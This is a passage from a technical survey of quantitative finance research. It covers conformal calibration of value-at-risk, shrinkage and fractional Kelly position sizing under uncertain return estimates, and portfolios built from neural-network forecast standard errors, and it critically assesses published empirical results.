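*w*ᵢ = exp(−λ(*t* − *i*)) × exp(−‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ₜ‖²/(2*h*²))

The first factor shrinks with age, at a rate set by λ. The second is smaller when market conditions on day *i* were less like today's. The conditions *z* are volatility over the previous 21 trading days and the average size of returns over the previous five. The parameter *h* sets how strict the comparison is. If the effective sample becomes too small, the program drops the second factor.

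The main test used daily returns of the whole US stock market. Schmitt chose the settings on data up to January 2018 and tested them on the next 1,751 trading days, a period that runs to the end of 2024 and includes the Covid crash. The table shows results for a slow base model that calculates its VaR from the previous 500 days. The target is 1% in both breach columns.

| Method | Breaches, all days | Breaches, most volatile fifth of days | Average VaR |
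|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal inference | 1.48% | 2.29% | 4.57% |
| Recency weights | 0.86% | 1.14% | 4.93% |
| Recency and regime weights | 0.63% | 0.86% | 5.21% |

With the adaptive method, breaches on volatile days were more than twice as frequent as intended, which is consistent with the crash objection. The method widens the buffer only after a breach, while the weighted methods can respond as soon as volatility rises.

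These percentages are based on few breaches. The most volatile fifth contains about 350 days, so the three rates correspond to eight, four and three breaches, compared with an expected 3.5. Some of the improvement also comes from greater caution overall, since the average VaR was 14% higher with regime weights than with the adaptive method. A bank or trader who sizes positions by VaR would have had to hold smaller positions throughout.

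Schmitt then applied the same settings to 16 portfolios of US stocks, grouped by industry or by company size and valuation. The breach rate on the most volatile days averaged 1.64% with the adaptive method, 1.21% with recency weights and 0.82% with regime weights. This supports the main result, but the portfolios share many stocks and cover the same crashes, so they are far from 16 independent tests.

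A better volatility model made regime weights unnecessary. With a GARCH base model, every conformal method had a breach rate between 0.29% and 0.57% on the most volatile days of the market test. Breaches were instead concentrated in the calmest fifth of days, where the adaptive method's rate was 2.85%. The test sorts days by volatility over the preceding month, so a day when the market falls suddenly after a quiet month counts as calm. Low breach rates in the volatile group therefore do not show that a method covers the first day of a crash.

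Conformal calibration also could not make up for a poor base model. With the slow model, breaches still clustered predictably whichever method Schmitt used, even when their overall number was about right.

The guarantee for weighted methods depends on how closely the past resembles the present. Schmitt shows that, if errors are independent once market conditions are known, coverage is at least 1 − α − 2*d*. Here *d* is the weighted average distance between past error distributions and today's, measured as the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. A distance of 0.02 lowers the guaranteed coverage of a 99% VaR to 95%, which allows five times as many breaches as intended. In a new kind of crisis, there may be no similar past day, and nobody can calculate *d* in advance. Weighted methods also lack the long-run guarantee of adaptive conformal inference.

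A program can combine weights with feedback. *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (Oancea, 2026) does this and compares the result with six alternatives on 48 economic and financial series. The combined method's coverage on its worst series was 80.7%, against 75.0% for a competing method with narrower intervals. Its coverage also stayed closest to the target during the inflation surge of 2021 to 2023. But when Oancea removed parts of the method, the weights accounted for only a small part of its reliability. Together with the GARCH result, this suggests that regime weights are mainly useful for correcting models that adapt slowly.

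### Separate guarantees for groups of days

Another approach is to require the target coverage within each group of days. The program groups days by information available beforehand, such as recent volatility, and calibrates each group's intervals only on past errors from that group. If errors within a group are exchangeable, the original guarantee holds for that group.

Oliveira and colleagues tested this in 2022 on minute-by-minute returns of the euro, Brent crude oil and S&P 500 futures during 2021, with a 90% coverage target. They classified a minute as volatile or calm by the standard deviation of the previous ten returns. With 500 calibration minutes split between the two groups, coverage in volatile minutes was between 87.1% and 88.9%. With 5,000 calibration minutes, it rose to between 89.3% and 89.9%. Coverage in calm minutes was close to 90% throughout.

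The gaps are small, but the test is easy because 2021 had no stock-market crash and minute-by-minute data supply thousands of errors for calibration within days. With daily data, a 99% limit is finite only if the group contains at least 99 past errors. Collecting that many takes about two years for the most volatile fifth of days and about 39 years for the most volatile 1%, the days a trader worries about most. The market is unlikely to stay the same for 39 years.

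Cuonzo and Deliu note that exact coverage for every market condition is impossible without further assumptions about the data, so making the groups ever smaller does not solve the problem.

### Choosing portfolios and stocks

A few researchers use conformal prediction to decide what to buy. Kato (2024), in *Conformal Predictive Portfolio Selection*, calculates an interval for next month's return on each candidate portfolio. The method keeps the portfolios with the highest lower limits, then buys the one with the highest upper limit. For instance, three portfolios might have intervals of −4% to 5%, −5% to 8% and −12% to 15%. If the method keeps two, it drops the third because its lower limit is the lowest, then buys the second because its upper limit is higher than the first's.

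Kato tested this on Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and separately on Toyota, SoftBank and Keyence, using monthly returns from 2012 to 2018. In both markets, the conformal portfolios ended with higher cumulative returns than an equally weighted portfolio and portfolios based on several simple forecasting rules. The test excluded trading costs and covered only three well-known companies in each country, so it is weak evidence of an advantage.

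The guarantee applies to each candidate portfolio separately, but the method buys the one whose interval looks best. That interval is more likely than the others to be too optimistic, just as an optimiser favours overestimated assets, so its coverage can fall below the stated level.

In *Conformal Prediction for Reliable Stock Selections*, Kaya and Nguyen (2025) predict categories instead of returns. They rank stocks by future return divided by volatility, label the top group outperformers and the bottom group underperformers, and discard the middle. A conformal method then gives each stock one label, both or neither, depending on which labels fit the calibration data. A stock gets both labels when the model cannot distinguish between the categories at the chosen error rate.

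On 764 US stocks between January 2022 and January 2024, error rates were close to the stated levels for all four models tested, and most stocks received a single label. However, Kaya and Nguyen divided the data into training and test sets at random instead of by date. This makes the two sets nearly exchangeable by design, so the test cannot show whether the error rates would hold if the market changed. A trader would also have to deal with the discarded middle group, since nobody knows in advance which stocks will fall into it. The paper does not report what a portfolio based on the labels would have earned.

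## How large a position should be when the forecast is uncertain

To decide how much to buy, a trader needs a sizing rule as well as an interval around the forecast. The Kelly fraction μ/σ² is one such rule, but it gives the right size only if the trader knows the true expected excess return μ. Using raw estimates of μ led to ruinous positions in the earlier examples. The usual remedy is to reduce the estimate first, by an amount that depends on its uncertainty.

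### Shrinking the estimate

Suppose an investor measures an asset's average excess return over *T* years. This estimate, *m̂*, equals μ plus an error with standard deviation *s* = σ/√*T*. Suppose also that the true expected excess returns of such assets follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation τ (here τ is not the quantile level of the pinball loss), and that the investor uses this distribution, N(0, τ²), as a prior. Its mean is zero because the investor believes market prices usually leave no easy profit for buyers or short sellers.

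If the investor holds only a share *k* of the raw Kelly position, the position size is *km̂*/σ². By the growth formula, capital then grows faster than cash by

*km̂*μ/σ² − *k*²*m̂*²/(2σ²)

Over many such assets, *m̂*μ averages τ², because the estimation errors cancel out, and *m̂*² averages τ² + *s*². Average growth is therefore

[*k*τ² − *k*²(τ² + *s*²)/2]/σ²

and it peaks at

*k*\* = τ²/(τ² + *s*²)

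Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The posterior mean is *m* = *k*\**m̂*, and the best position is *m*/σ².

Suppose τ is 4%, volatility is 20%, and there are ten years of data. The standard error *s* is then 6.3%, and *k*\* is 0.0016/(0.0016 + 0.0040), or about 0.29. An estimate of 12% shrinks to 3.4%, and the position falls from 3 to 0.86. If the true excess return is 4%, the smaller position earns 1.96% a year more than cash, close to the maximum of 2%, while the position of 3 earns 6% a year less than cash.

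With these values, *k*\* equals *T*/(*T* + 25), so the prior has the same effect as 25 extra years of data with an average excess return of zero. The investor should use half of the raw estimate after 25 years and 80% of it after 100.

### Half Kelly and other shortcuts

Many gamblers and traders bet a fixed share of the Kelly amount, often half, which is called fractional Kelly. Rising and Wyner (2012), in *Partial Kelly Portfolios and Shrinkage Estimators*, prove that this is the same as betting the full Kelly amount on a shrunken estimate. For example, taking 29% of the Kelly position produces the same order as multiplying the estimate by 0.29 and taking the full Kelly position.

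They argue that fractional Kelly works well in practice by reducing estimation error, not by reducing risk. In 1,000 simulated trials with 25 randomly chosen US stocks, one portfolio used shrunken average returns and an estimated covariance matrix, and the other used raw average returns and the true covariance matrix. The first lost far less growth, even though its covariances contained errors.

Risk aversion is a separate reason to bet less. Rising and Wyner also show that an investor with relative risk aversion θ, a standard measure of how much someone dislikes risk, should hold about 1/θ of the Kelly position. Half Kelly therefore suits an investor with θ = 2 who knows the true return, or an investor with log utility (θ = 1) and 25 years of data in the example above. An investor with θ = 2 and 25 years of data should hold a quarter of the Kelly position.

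The Bayesian share requires a value for τ, which the investor may not have. Baker and McHale (2013), in *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty*, compare several ways to estimate the shrinkage for a bet and include a formula simple enough for the back of an envelope. The blogger simonm (2021), in *Never Go Full Kelly*, gives their rule of thumb as

share = edge²/(edge² + standard error²)

where the edge is the estimated chance of winning minus the chance implied by the odds. Suppose a bettor estimates a 60% chance of winning an even-money bet, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. The raw Kelly bet is 20% of capital. The edge is also 10 points, so the share is one half and the bet falls to 10%.

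Baker and McHale found that shrunken bets outperformed raw Kelly bets in a simulation and on tennis betting data. However, their rule uses the estimated edge where the Bayesian formula uses τ, so it shrinks the luckiest estimates least. It keeps 78% of the raw Kelly bet for the 12% return estimate. The table compares the rules when the prior is correct, with growth averaged over all the estimates an investor might get.

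| Rule | Share of a 12% estimate | Position | Average growth above cash, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly on the raw estimate | 100% | 3.0 | −3.0% |
| Shrinkage calculated from the estimate itself | 78% | 2.3 | −1.0% |
| Half Kelly | 50% | 1.5 | 0.25% |
| Bayesian shrinkage | 29% | 0.86 | 0.57% |

The rule of thumb beats raw Kelly, as it did for Baker and McHale, but in this example holding cash beats both. The rule of thumb would do better with more accurate estimates. An investor who knew every true return would earn 2%, far more than even the best rule earns.

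The right share also depends on how the bettor weighs different mistakes. In *Modified Kelly Criterion JSM Poster*, Chu, Wu and Swartz derived smaller bets for sports gambling and found that their sizes varied markedly with the loss function, the formula that penalises errors.

Li (2026), in *The Axiomatic Trader*, derives an upper limit on the share for a forecasting model. Suppose researchers fit *d* effective parameters to *n* independent observations, and the best possible forecast has an R² of ρ². The trader should then use at most

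1/(1 + *d*/(*n*ρ²))

of the Kelly position on the unshrunk forecast. With 30 years of monthly returns on one stock and an R² of 0.4%, *n*ρ² is only 1.44. A model with two parameters would already limit the trader to 42%, and full Kelly would lose money on average. This is another reason to fit one model to many stocks at once.

### The objection that a good point forecast is enough

The calculation so far has used the standard error to correct the estimate. It is not obvious that the uncertainty remaining after this correction should affect the size of the position.

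In *Portfolio choice and the Bayesian Kelly criterion* (1996), Browne and Whitt studied gamblers and investors who do not know the true odds. They proved that, for a simple sequence of bets and an investor with log utility, the best bet is a linear function of the posterior mean.

A coin bet at even money shows why. Suppose a bettor thinks the chance of winning is equally likely to be 40% or 80%. If the bettor stakes a fraction *f* of capital, expected log growth is the average of two expressions:

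½[0.4 log(1 + *f*) + 0.6 log(1 − *f*)] + ½[0.8 log(1 + *f*) + 0.2 log(1 − *f*)] = 0.6 log(1 + *f*) + 0.4 log(1 − *f*)

The right-hand side is also the expected growth of someone who is certain that the chance is 60%. Both bettors should stake 20%.

For a position in a stock, the argument has three premises:

1. The investor wants to maximise expected log wealth.
2. Over a short period, expected log growth is *f*μ − *f*²σ²/2. This is linear in μ, so averaging over the possible values of μ simply replaces it with the posterior mean *m*.
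3. The forecast is already that posterior mean.

The best position is then *m*/σ², however uncertain μ remains. The trader needs to know the volatility but doesn't need an interval around the expected return. Uncertainty about μ does slightly increase the variance of the outcome, but in the running example this reduces a position held for a week by less than 0.1%.

The comments on *Never Go Full Kelly*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, contain a long argument about this point. simonm had claimed that full Kelly is too much whenever the bettor is uncertain about the probability, because betting too much reduces growth more than betting too little. A commenter, Abram, objected that a best-estimate probability already accounts for this uncertainty. If events that a bettor considers 60% likely happen 60% of the time, staking the full Kelly amount on each maximises long-run growth.

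simonm replied that they were averaging over different things. simonm held the true probability fixed and averaged over the estimates a bettor might make. Abram held the estimate fixed and averaged over the true probabilities it might represent. Each calculation is correct for a different kind of estimate. A raw estimate needs shrinking, and a posterior mean does not. Li reaches the same conclusion: a trader should bet in full on a forecast already shrunk to its posterior mean. But simonm also said that the bettor's probabilities were calibrated, and Abram was right that this concedes the main assumption of the objection.

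simonm's other argument survives in a different form. The market may know things that the bettor does not, so the bettor should average the two probabilities, with weights that reflect how much each side knows. If the market price implies 50%, the bettor's own estimate is 60%, and both deserve equal weight, the combined estimate is 55%. The stake falls from 20% to 10%, which is half Kelly on the original estimate and full Kelly on the combined one. For a stock trader, the prior mean of zero does a similar job.

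A simulation in *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates* (Metel, 2017) supports the objection. The bettor has a statistical model of each horse's chances, and Metel draws the model's true coefficients at random around the estimated ones. Over four experiments with 2,500 trials each, bets based on the average of all plausible probabilities, as the objection recommends, produced a total expected log growth of 18.5, compared with 18.1 for bets based on the plain estimates.

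Half Kelly reached only 13.3. The true coefficients were scattered around the estimates, so the estimates were already roughly the posterior means and the bets did not need to be halved. A trader who halves the positions from a heavily regularised model may make the same mistake, because training has already pulled the model's forecasts towards zero.

### Forecasts that need different amounts of shrinkage

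The objection's third premise is the easiest to challenge, because a trader usually needs *s* to calculate the posterior mean. A fixed share works only if every forecast is equally precise. Otherwise, it is too large for some forecasts and too small for others.

Stocks X and Y from the discussion of ensembles both had an average forecast of 15 basis points and a volatility of 150, but the disagreement between the models' forecasts was 20 basis points for X and 1.4 for Y. Suppose this disagreement is a good measure of *s*, and τ is 10 basis points.

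| | Stock X | Stock Y |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the forecast to use | 19% | 98% |
| Shrunken forecast, in basis points | 2.9 | 14.7 |
| Kelly position | 1.3 | 6.5 |

A program that received only the two raw averages would take a position of 6.7 in both. Estimation uncertainty therefore has a large effect on position size, even for a log investor, by changing the forecast. A model that shrank the averages internally could output the shrunken forecasts of 2.9 and 14.7 and nothing else about μ.

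When precision is constant, a trader can estimate the right share without knowing *s* by regressing later returns on past forecasts. The slope is the share, but measuring it accurately takes many forecasts. In the example with ten years of data, regressing the following year's returns on 100 independent forecasts would give the slope a standard error of about 0.27, almost as large as the slope itself.

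### Investors who dislike unknown odds

Others reply by rejecting the first premise. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins, although nothing suggests that the second favours either colour. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion. An investor who has it cares about the width of the posterior in itself.

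An investor can turn this preference into a position by planning for the worst plausible expected return. In the example, the posterior mean is 3.43% and the posterior standard deviation is 3.38%. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves an expected return of 0.05%, and the position falls from 0.86 to 0.01. If the range of plausible expected returns includes zero, the investor holds no position. The portfolio version of this rule penalises assets with uncertain forecasts.

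If the prior is right, subtracting one standard deviation would keep the investor out of the market in about 89 cases out of 100 and reduce average growth from 0.57% a year to 0.11%.

Metel tested a similar restriction, which allowed only bets that would not reduce expected log wealth under a given share of the plausible probabilities:

| Share of plausible probabilities | Total expected log growth |
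|---|---|
| No restriction | 18.47 |
| 60% | 18.48 |
| 75% | 17.86 |
| 90% | 14.60 |

The tiny gain at 60% must be luck, because a restriction cannot improve on the best unrestricted bet when the bettor's beliefs are correct. Ambiguity aversion is a legitimate preference, but an investor who acts on it should expect slower growth, at least when the prior is sound.

### Loans, long horizons and ruin

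A limit on borrowing does not by itself make the width of the posterior matter. Growth rises steadily up to the Kelly position, so an investor with log utility whose position is capped at 1 takes the smaller of *m*/σ² and 1.

The uncertainty of a forecast matters when losses can end the strategy. Suppose two investors each put all their capital into an asset with an annual volatility of 20%. Both expect an annual excess return of 4%, but one is certain of that figure and the other has a posterior standard deviation of 4% around it. Their expected log growth is the same. If neither changes the position for ten years, the first has an 8% chance of finishing with less than half of what they would have had in cash, and the second has a 12% chance. A fund whose lenders or clients would leave after such a loss has reason to care about the difference.

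Long horizons also matter for investors who are more cautious than log utility implies. Suppose an investor with risk aversion θ keeps a constant position for *H* years and learns nothing new about μ. If *v* is the posterior variance, the best position is approximately

*m*/(θσ² + (θ − 1)*vH*)

For a log investor, θ is 1 and the term with *v* disappears. With θ = 3 and a ten-year horizon, the running example gives a position of 0.24, compared with 0.29 if the investor were certain of the posterior mean. This reduction is much smaller than the 71% reduction from the initial shrinkage.

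An investor may reject the assumption of log utility. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* argues that the best reasons for using the Kelly rule depend on it. *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* (2026), another online essay, argues that the rule is too timid for people with many years of earnings ahead. In a game with a 75% chance of doubling the stake and a 25% chance of losing it, Kelly recommends staking half of one's wealth. Counting future earnings worth 20% of current wealth raises the stake to 60% of current wealth. In the comments, however, the essay's author accepts that real bettors do not know their exact edge.

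The second premise fails for large positions, where the growth formula is inaccurate and one sudden fall in the price can wipe out all the investor's capital. For these positions, the investor needs to know about the extreme losses in the predictive distribution, which neither the posterior mean nor an interval around the expected return describes.

### When the prior is wrong

All these calculations assume a correct prior. Suppose the investor assumes that τ, the spread of true expected returns, is 4%, and so uses 29% of each estimate. If τ is really 2%, the best share is 9%, and the investor's wealth grows 0.16% a year more slowly than cash. If τ is really 8%, the best share is 62%, but the investor still earns 3.5% out of a possible 4.9%. Because trusting the estimates too much can be worse than holding cash, an investor who is unsure of τ has some reason to choose a low value.

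In *Underbetting the Market*, Grant and Johnstone illustrate the same asymmetry with a coin toss. Each bet costs 50 cents and pays $1 for heads, while cash earns 5% per round. The bettor believes heads has a 60% chance.

| True chance of heads | Growth per round at full Kelly | Growth per round at 30% Kelly | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.2% | 5.6% | 5% |
| 52.5% | 3.8% | 4.9% | 5% |

At 52.5%, the bet has the same expected return as cash, so the bettor has no edge. The smaller stake lowers growth by 0.6 percentage points if the belief is right and raises it by 1.1 points if the belief is wrong.

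Grant and Johnstone also examined monthly US stock market returns from 1926 to 2024. With hindsight, the growth-maximising position was 2.21. If months like the worst 2.5% had a 6% probability in future, the best position would drop to 0.25.

Most of the drop in position size comes from a lower expected return, rather than from caution about uncertainty itself. When the chance of a bad month rises from 3% to 6%, the average monthly excess return falls from 0.58% to 0.10%, while the variance rises by only about a quarter. An investor who included the extra risk of bad months in the posterior mean would choose nearly the same position.

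Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki (2025), in *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options*, suggest hedging with a put option, which gains value when the stock falls, instead of taking a smaller position. In their model, the stock moves up or down by a fixed factor each period, and the investor may have misjudged the size of the moves. Adding the option leaves growth unchanged if the investor's estimate is correct. If it is wrong, the error affects the portfolios with and without the option differently, and a suitable mixture of the two protects long-run growth. However, the model prices the option using the investor's wrong estimate, and real option prices would not necessarily contain the same error.

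A Bayesian can answer that the calculation should include uncertainty about the prior too. An investor who is unsure of τ can average over its possible values, and the result is still a posterior mean. The investor can account for model failure in the same way. If there is a 20% chance that the relation behind the forecast has ended and the true excess return is zero, the posterior mean falls by a fifth, from 3.4% to 2.7%, and the position falls from 0.86 to 0.69.

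This answer works only for possibilities that the investor has thought of and can assign a reasonable probability to. The investor cannot estimate the 20% from data collected while the relation held.

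## Portfolios that use forecast confidence

A trader who can choose among hundreds of stocks can use estimation uncertainty to decide which stocks to hold and how much of each. Several research teams have tested this on decades of US stock returns, and all of them report better results than with point forecasts alone. The reasons for the improvement are less clear. Part of it comes from holding less, part probably comes from avoiding volatile stocks, and some of the gains are too small to distinguish from luck.

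### Standard errors for a neural network

Liao, Neuhierl and colleagues (2025), in *The Uncertainty of Machine Learning Predictions in Asset Pricing*, provide the most detailed test of portfolios that use forecast confidence. They first had to work out how uncertain a neural network's forecasts are. A network may learn from a million monthly stock returns, but many are partly redundant because stocks move together.

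Liao and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the error in a forecast expected return comes almost entirely from shocks that many stocks share. Because these shocks average out over time but not across stocks, quadrupling the months of data would halve the standard error, but quadrupling the number of stocks would hardly change it.

The proof also shows that the size of this error does not depend on which machine-learning method produced the forecast, provided the method meets certain conditions. A researcher can therefore calculate the standard error for a simple regression, which has an exact formula, and use it for the neural network's forecast.

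The alternative is a bootstrap, which measures how much the forecasts change when the network is retrained on artificial data. The program multiplies all of a month's forecast errors by one random number, adds the results to the forecasts to create artificial returns, and trains the network on these for ten more rounds. It repeats this many times and measures the spread of the resulting forecasts. Starting from the trained network each time, instead of training a new one, saves most of the computing time.

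All stocks must share the same random number in a given month. In simulations with 500 stocks and 240 months, the version with shared numbers and the shortcut both measured the uncertainty roughly correctly. Versions with a separate number for each stock greatly understated it because they treated the stocks' errors as independent.

The theory assumes that the relation between a company's characteristics and its expected return stays the same, and that the network is not too complex for the data. The standard errors therefore measure estimation uncertainty but not the risk that the model fails.

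### The non-participation zone

Liao and colleagues turn standard errors into positions using the worst-case rule for ambiguity-averse investors, in a form that Garlappi, Uppal and Wang published in 2007. The investor assumes that every true expected return is at the worst point of its confidence interval, which is the bottom for a stock they own and the top for one they have shorted. The investor then chooses the portfolio that does best under that assumption.

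With a single asset, an estimated excess return *m̂*, volatility σ and risk aversion θ, the best position is

sign(*m̂*) × max(|*m̂*| − *q*, 0)/(θσ²)

where *q* is half the width of the interval. If the forecast is closer to zero than *q*, the investor holds nothing. Economists call this range of forecasts the non-participation zone. Outside the zone, the investor subtracts *q* from the size of the forecast and then applies the usual formula.

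For a 25%, 50% or 75% confidence interval, *q* is 0.32, 0.67 or 1.15 standard errors. Suppose two stocks both have a forecast of 0.8% a month, but the standard error is 0.5 percentage points for one and 1.5 points for the other:

| Confidence level | Forecast used with a standard error of 0.5 | Forecast used with a standard error of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.80% | 0.80% |
| 25% | 0.64% | 0.32% |
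| 50% | 0.46% | No position |
| 75% | 0.22% | No position |

The 50% level is still a lenient standard. If a stock's true expected excess return were zero, its forecast would fall outside the zone half the time.

With several assets, a worst-case investor loses *q* for every unit of each asset held, long or short. The portfolio problem becomes

minimise (θ/2)**w**′Σ**w** − **w**′**m̂** + Σᵢ *q*ᵢ|*w*ᵢ|

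where the first Σ is the covariance matrix and Σᵢ is a sum over assets. Statisticians know this form as the lasso, a method that penalises the absolute size of each coefficient and sets many of them to exactly zero. Other researchers had already used similar penalties to choose portfolios. Liao and colleagues add an economic reason for the penalty and a rule for its size, which is *q*ᵢ for asset *i*.

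In this version, the investor leaves out asset *i* if

|*m̂*ᵢ − θ Σⱼ σᵢⱼ*w*ⱼ| ≤ *q*ᵢ

where σᵢⱼ is the covariance between assets *i* and *j*, and the sum covers the other assets. The term after the minus sign is the return that would just compensate for the risk that asset *i* shares with the rest of the portfolio. A stock with a high forecast can therefore stay out if it closely resembles a stock the investor already owns.

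This helps with the two bank stocks whose forecasts were off by one percentage point each. The ordinary optimiser bought shares of bank A worth 5.6 times the investor's capital and shorted shares of bank B worth 4.4 times capital, and capital shrank by 1.8% a year. With *q* set to one percentage point and θ to 1, the investor holds 1.25 times capital in A and nothing in B. Capital then grows 3.1% a year faster than cash, close to the best possible 3.2%.

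That value of *q* happens to match the errors. With ten years of data, each bank's standard error is 6.3 percentage points, so a 50% interval gives a *q* of 4.3. At that value, the investor holds only 0.43 of A and earns 1.8% a year. The rule is so cautious partly because it allows for every forecast being at the worst end of its interval at once. For a portfolio that is long A and short B, this would mean overestimating A and underestimating B, which rarely happens when the two stocks move together.

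### Results for the largest firms

Liao and colleagues trained a network on 123 company characteristics, using data going back to 1955. They tested it over the 468 months from January 1983 to December 2021, retraining it once a year. To avoid stocks that are hard to trade, they built portfolios from the 500, 750 and 1,000 largest firms with 20 years of history. They used whichever of the two standard errors was larger.

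The last column of the table shows the estimated drawdown for an investor who simply held less of the ordinary portfolio, reducing the holding to match the volatility in that row.

| Portfolio | Sharpe ratio | Volatility | Maximum drawdown | Ordinary portfolio at the same volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 firms, ordinary | 1.15 | 26.3% | 68% | 68% |
| 500 firms, 25% level | 1.19 | 15.9% | 49% | 50% |
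| 500 firms, 50% level | 1.24 | 8.7% | 27% | 32% |
| 500 firms, 75% level | 1.11 | 4.3% | 11% | 17% |
| 1,000 firms, ordinary | 1.16 | 29.2% | 68% | 68% |
| 1,000 firms, 25% level | 1.38 | 17.5% | 46% | 50% |
| 1,000 firms, 50% level | 1.46 | 10.7% | 19% | 34% |
| 1,000 firms, 75% level | 0.95 | 9.2% | 7% | 30% |

For the 500 largest firms, the portfolio at the 50% level had a maximum drawdown of 27%, compared with 68% for the ordinary portfolio, but it was also only a third as volatile. The ordinary portfolio's drawdown left 32% of the capital. An investor who held a third as much of that portfolio would have kept roughly the cube root of 0.32, or 68%, of the capital and lost about 32%. Monthly rebalancing would probably bring the loss closer to 30%. Nearly all of the reduction in drawdown therefore came from holding less, which an investor can do without standard errors.

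Holding less also reduced the average excess return from 30.4% to 10.7% a year. By the growth formula, capital grew about 27% a year faster than cash with the ordinary portfolio and 10% faster with the cautious one, before trading costs.

The Sharpe ratio gives a fairer comparison because it does not change when an investor scales a whole portfolio up or down. Scaled to a volatility of 8.7%, the ordinary portfolio would have returned 10.0% a year, so using forecast confidence added 0.7 percentage points.

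The results for 1,000 firms are stronger. At the 50% level, the Sharpe ratio rose from 1.16 to 1.46, and the drawdown was 19%, well below the 34% expected from holding less alone. This may be because forecasts vary more in reliability across smaller firms, which would make the rule more useful.

At the 75% level, the Sharpe ratio was lower than the ordinary portfolio's for all three groups of firms. With 1,000 firms, this was largely because the portfolio gained 39% in a single month. That month accounts for almost half of the variance over 39 years, and without it the Sharpe ratio would have been about 1.14. The rule typically set 89% of the positions to zero at this level, so a few stocks could have a large effect on the portfolio.

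The number of stocks held also changed over time. In November 1987, the month after a stock-market crash, the rule set many more positions to zero than in the later month Liao and colleagues use for comparison. Some of the benefit may therefore come from cutting exposure after turbulent periods.

### Buying only when the forecast is significant

Most mutual funds do not sell short, so Liao and colleagues also tested portfolios without short sales. One portfolio holds equal amounts of the stocks with the highest forecasts. The other is limited to stocks whose forecasts are significantly above zero, and holds those with the highest forecasts.

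Among thousands of stocks, many forecasts would pass an ordinary significance test by luck. Liao and colleagues therefore use a standard correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the stocks that pass. With 1,000 stocks and a limit of 5%, for example, 100 stocks can pass if the 100th smallest *p*-value is at most 0.5%. (The *p*-value is the chance of a forecast at least this high if the true expected excess return were zero.)

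| Stocks considered | Maximum number bought | Sharpe ratio, highest forecasts | Sharpe ratio, highest significant forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 1.37 | 1.51 |
| All | 500 | 1.17 | 1.40 |
| Without the smallest quarter | 100 | 0.81 | 1.09 |
| Without the smallest quarter | 500 | 0.93 | 1.10 |

In the third row, the average return rose from 26.9% to 29.2% a year while volatility fell from 33.2% to 26.7%. This is better evidence for using forecast confidence than the drawdown figures, because both portfolios held stocks rather than cash.

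But the two portfolios may not have held the same number of stocks. Without the smallest quarter of firms, the significance portfolios with limits of 200 and 500 stocks had exactly the same best and worst months. Fewer than 200 stocks probably passed the test in those months, so the two limits produced the same portfolio. A portfolio of only the top 150 forecasts will usually earn more than one of the top 500, even without a significance test. But this doesn't explain the improvement with a limit of 100, unless fewer than 100 stocks often passed.

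### Sorting by the edge of the forecast range

Researchers normally sort stocks by their forecast returns. *Uncertainty-Adjusted Sorting for Asset Pricing with Machine Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a smaller change to this procedure, which is to put a range around each forecast and sort by the edges of the ranges instead.

A simple version would rank stocks to buy by the lower edge of each forecast's range. If stock C has a forecast of 1.2% and a range of ±1.0 points, its lower edge is 0.2%. Stock D has a forecast of 0.9% and a range of ±0.4 points, so its lower edge is 0.5%. D then ranks above C, although its forecast is lower.

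On US stocks, this kind of sorting improved portfolio performance across a broad set of machine-learning models, with the largest gains for the more flexible ones. The gains came mainly from lower volatility and depended on differences in uncertainty between stocks rather than changes over time. They persisted when Liu and colleagues built the ranges from partial or misspecified information about uncertainty.

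This robustness lets a trader benefit from a rough measure, but it weakens the argument that the trader needs to know the estimation uncertainty. If an inaccurate measure also works, the gains may come from something else it shares with an accurate one. The measures can't be pure noise, because random adjustments would only scramble the ranking.

Sanderink writes that Liu and colleagues build their ranges from each model's recent forecast errors. For a single stock, these errors come almost entirely from volatility, so a range built from them would barely widen if the forecast became much less reliable.

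Sorting stocks by such ranges therefore mostly moves money from volatile stocks to calm ones. This would explain why portfolio volatility falls, why differences between stocks matter most and why misspecified measures still work. This explanation is inferred from the results, and Liu and colleagues did not test it directly. A direct test would compare their ranges with ranges based only on each stock's past volatility.

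LeCompte's *Machine Learning Predictions of Stock Returns and Volatilities* summarises a test that sorted US stocks by a neural network's predictions of both return and volatility between 1991 and 2020. Sorting by both raised the Sharpe ratio by 1.0 over sorting by predicted return alone when each stock received the same amount of money, and by 0.4 when larger companies received more. Both figures exclude trading costs. Adding predicted volatility can thus produce large gains without any measure of estimation uncertainty.

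*When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) compares disagreement and volatility as ways to select reliable forecasts. The average error across all forecasts from a group of AI advisors was 15.2 percentage points. It was 10.3 points for the quarter of forecasts on which the advisors disagreed least, and 8.0 points for the quarter of assets with the lowest past volatility. But predicting no change for those low-volatility assets also gave an average error of 8.0 points, so selecting by volatility had found assets that were easier to predict rather than better forecasts. Volatility's advantage over disagreement also disappeared when the researchers left out one of the test periods.

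These gains may also not carry over to models that rank stocks instead of forecasting returns. Sanderink applied Liu and colleagues' sorting rule to a ranking model and found that almost no adjustment worked best. A later section explains why.

### Two earlier tests

Allena (2021), in *Three Essays on Estimation Uncertainty*, calculated standard errors for the neural-network design of Gu, Kelly and Xiu. Allena's "confident" version of the usual long-short portfolio trades only stocks whose forecasts are precise. It earned 3.61% a month with equal amounts in each stock, compared with 2.52% for the usual version. With more money in larger companies, the monthly returns were 2.21% and 1.48%.

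Here the improvement came from higher returns, so smaller holdings cannot explain it. Allena also found that forecasts for long positions tended to be more precise, which helps investors who cannot sell short. The standard errors rose sharply after financial shocks.

In *Empirical Asset Pricing via Ensemble Gaussian Process Regression*, Filipović and Pasricha (2022) used a Bayesian method that measures the uncertainty of every forecast. The method assumes that companies with similar characteristics have similar expected returns, so a company unlike those in the training data gets a more uncertain forecast. Doubling the amount of data makes the calculation take eight times as long, so Filipović and Pasricha divided the data into subsets, fitted a model to each, and combined the results.

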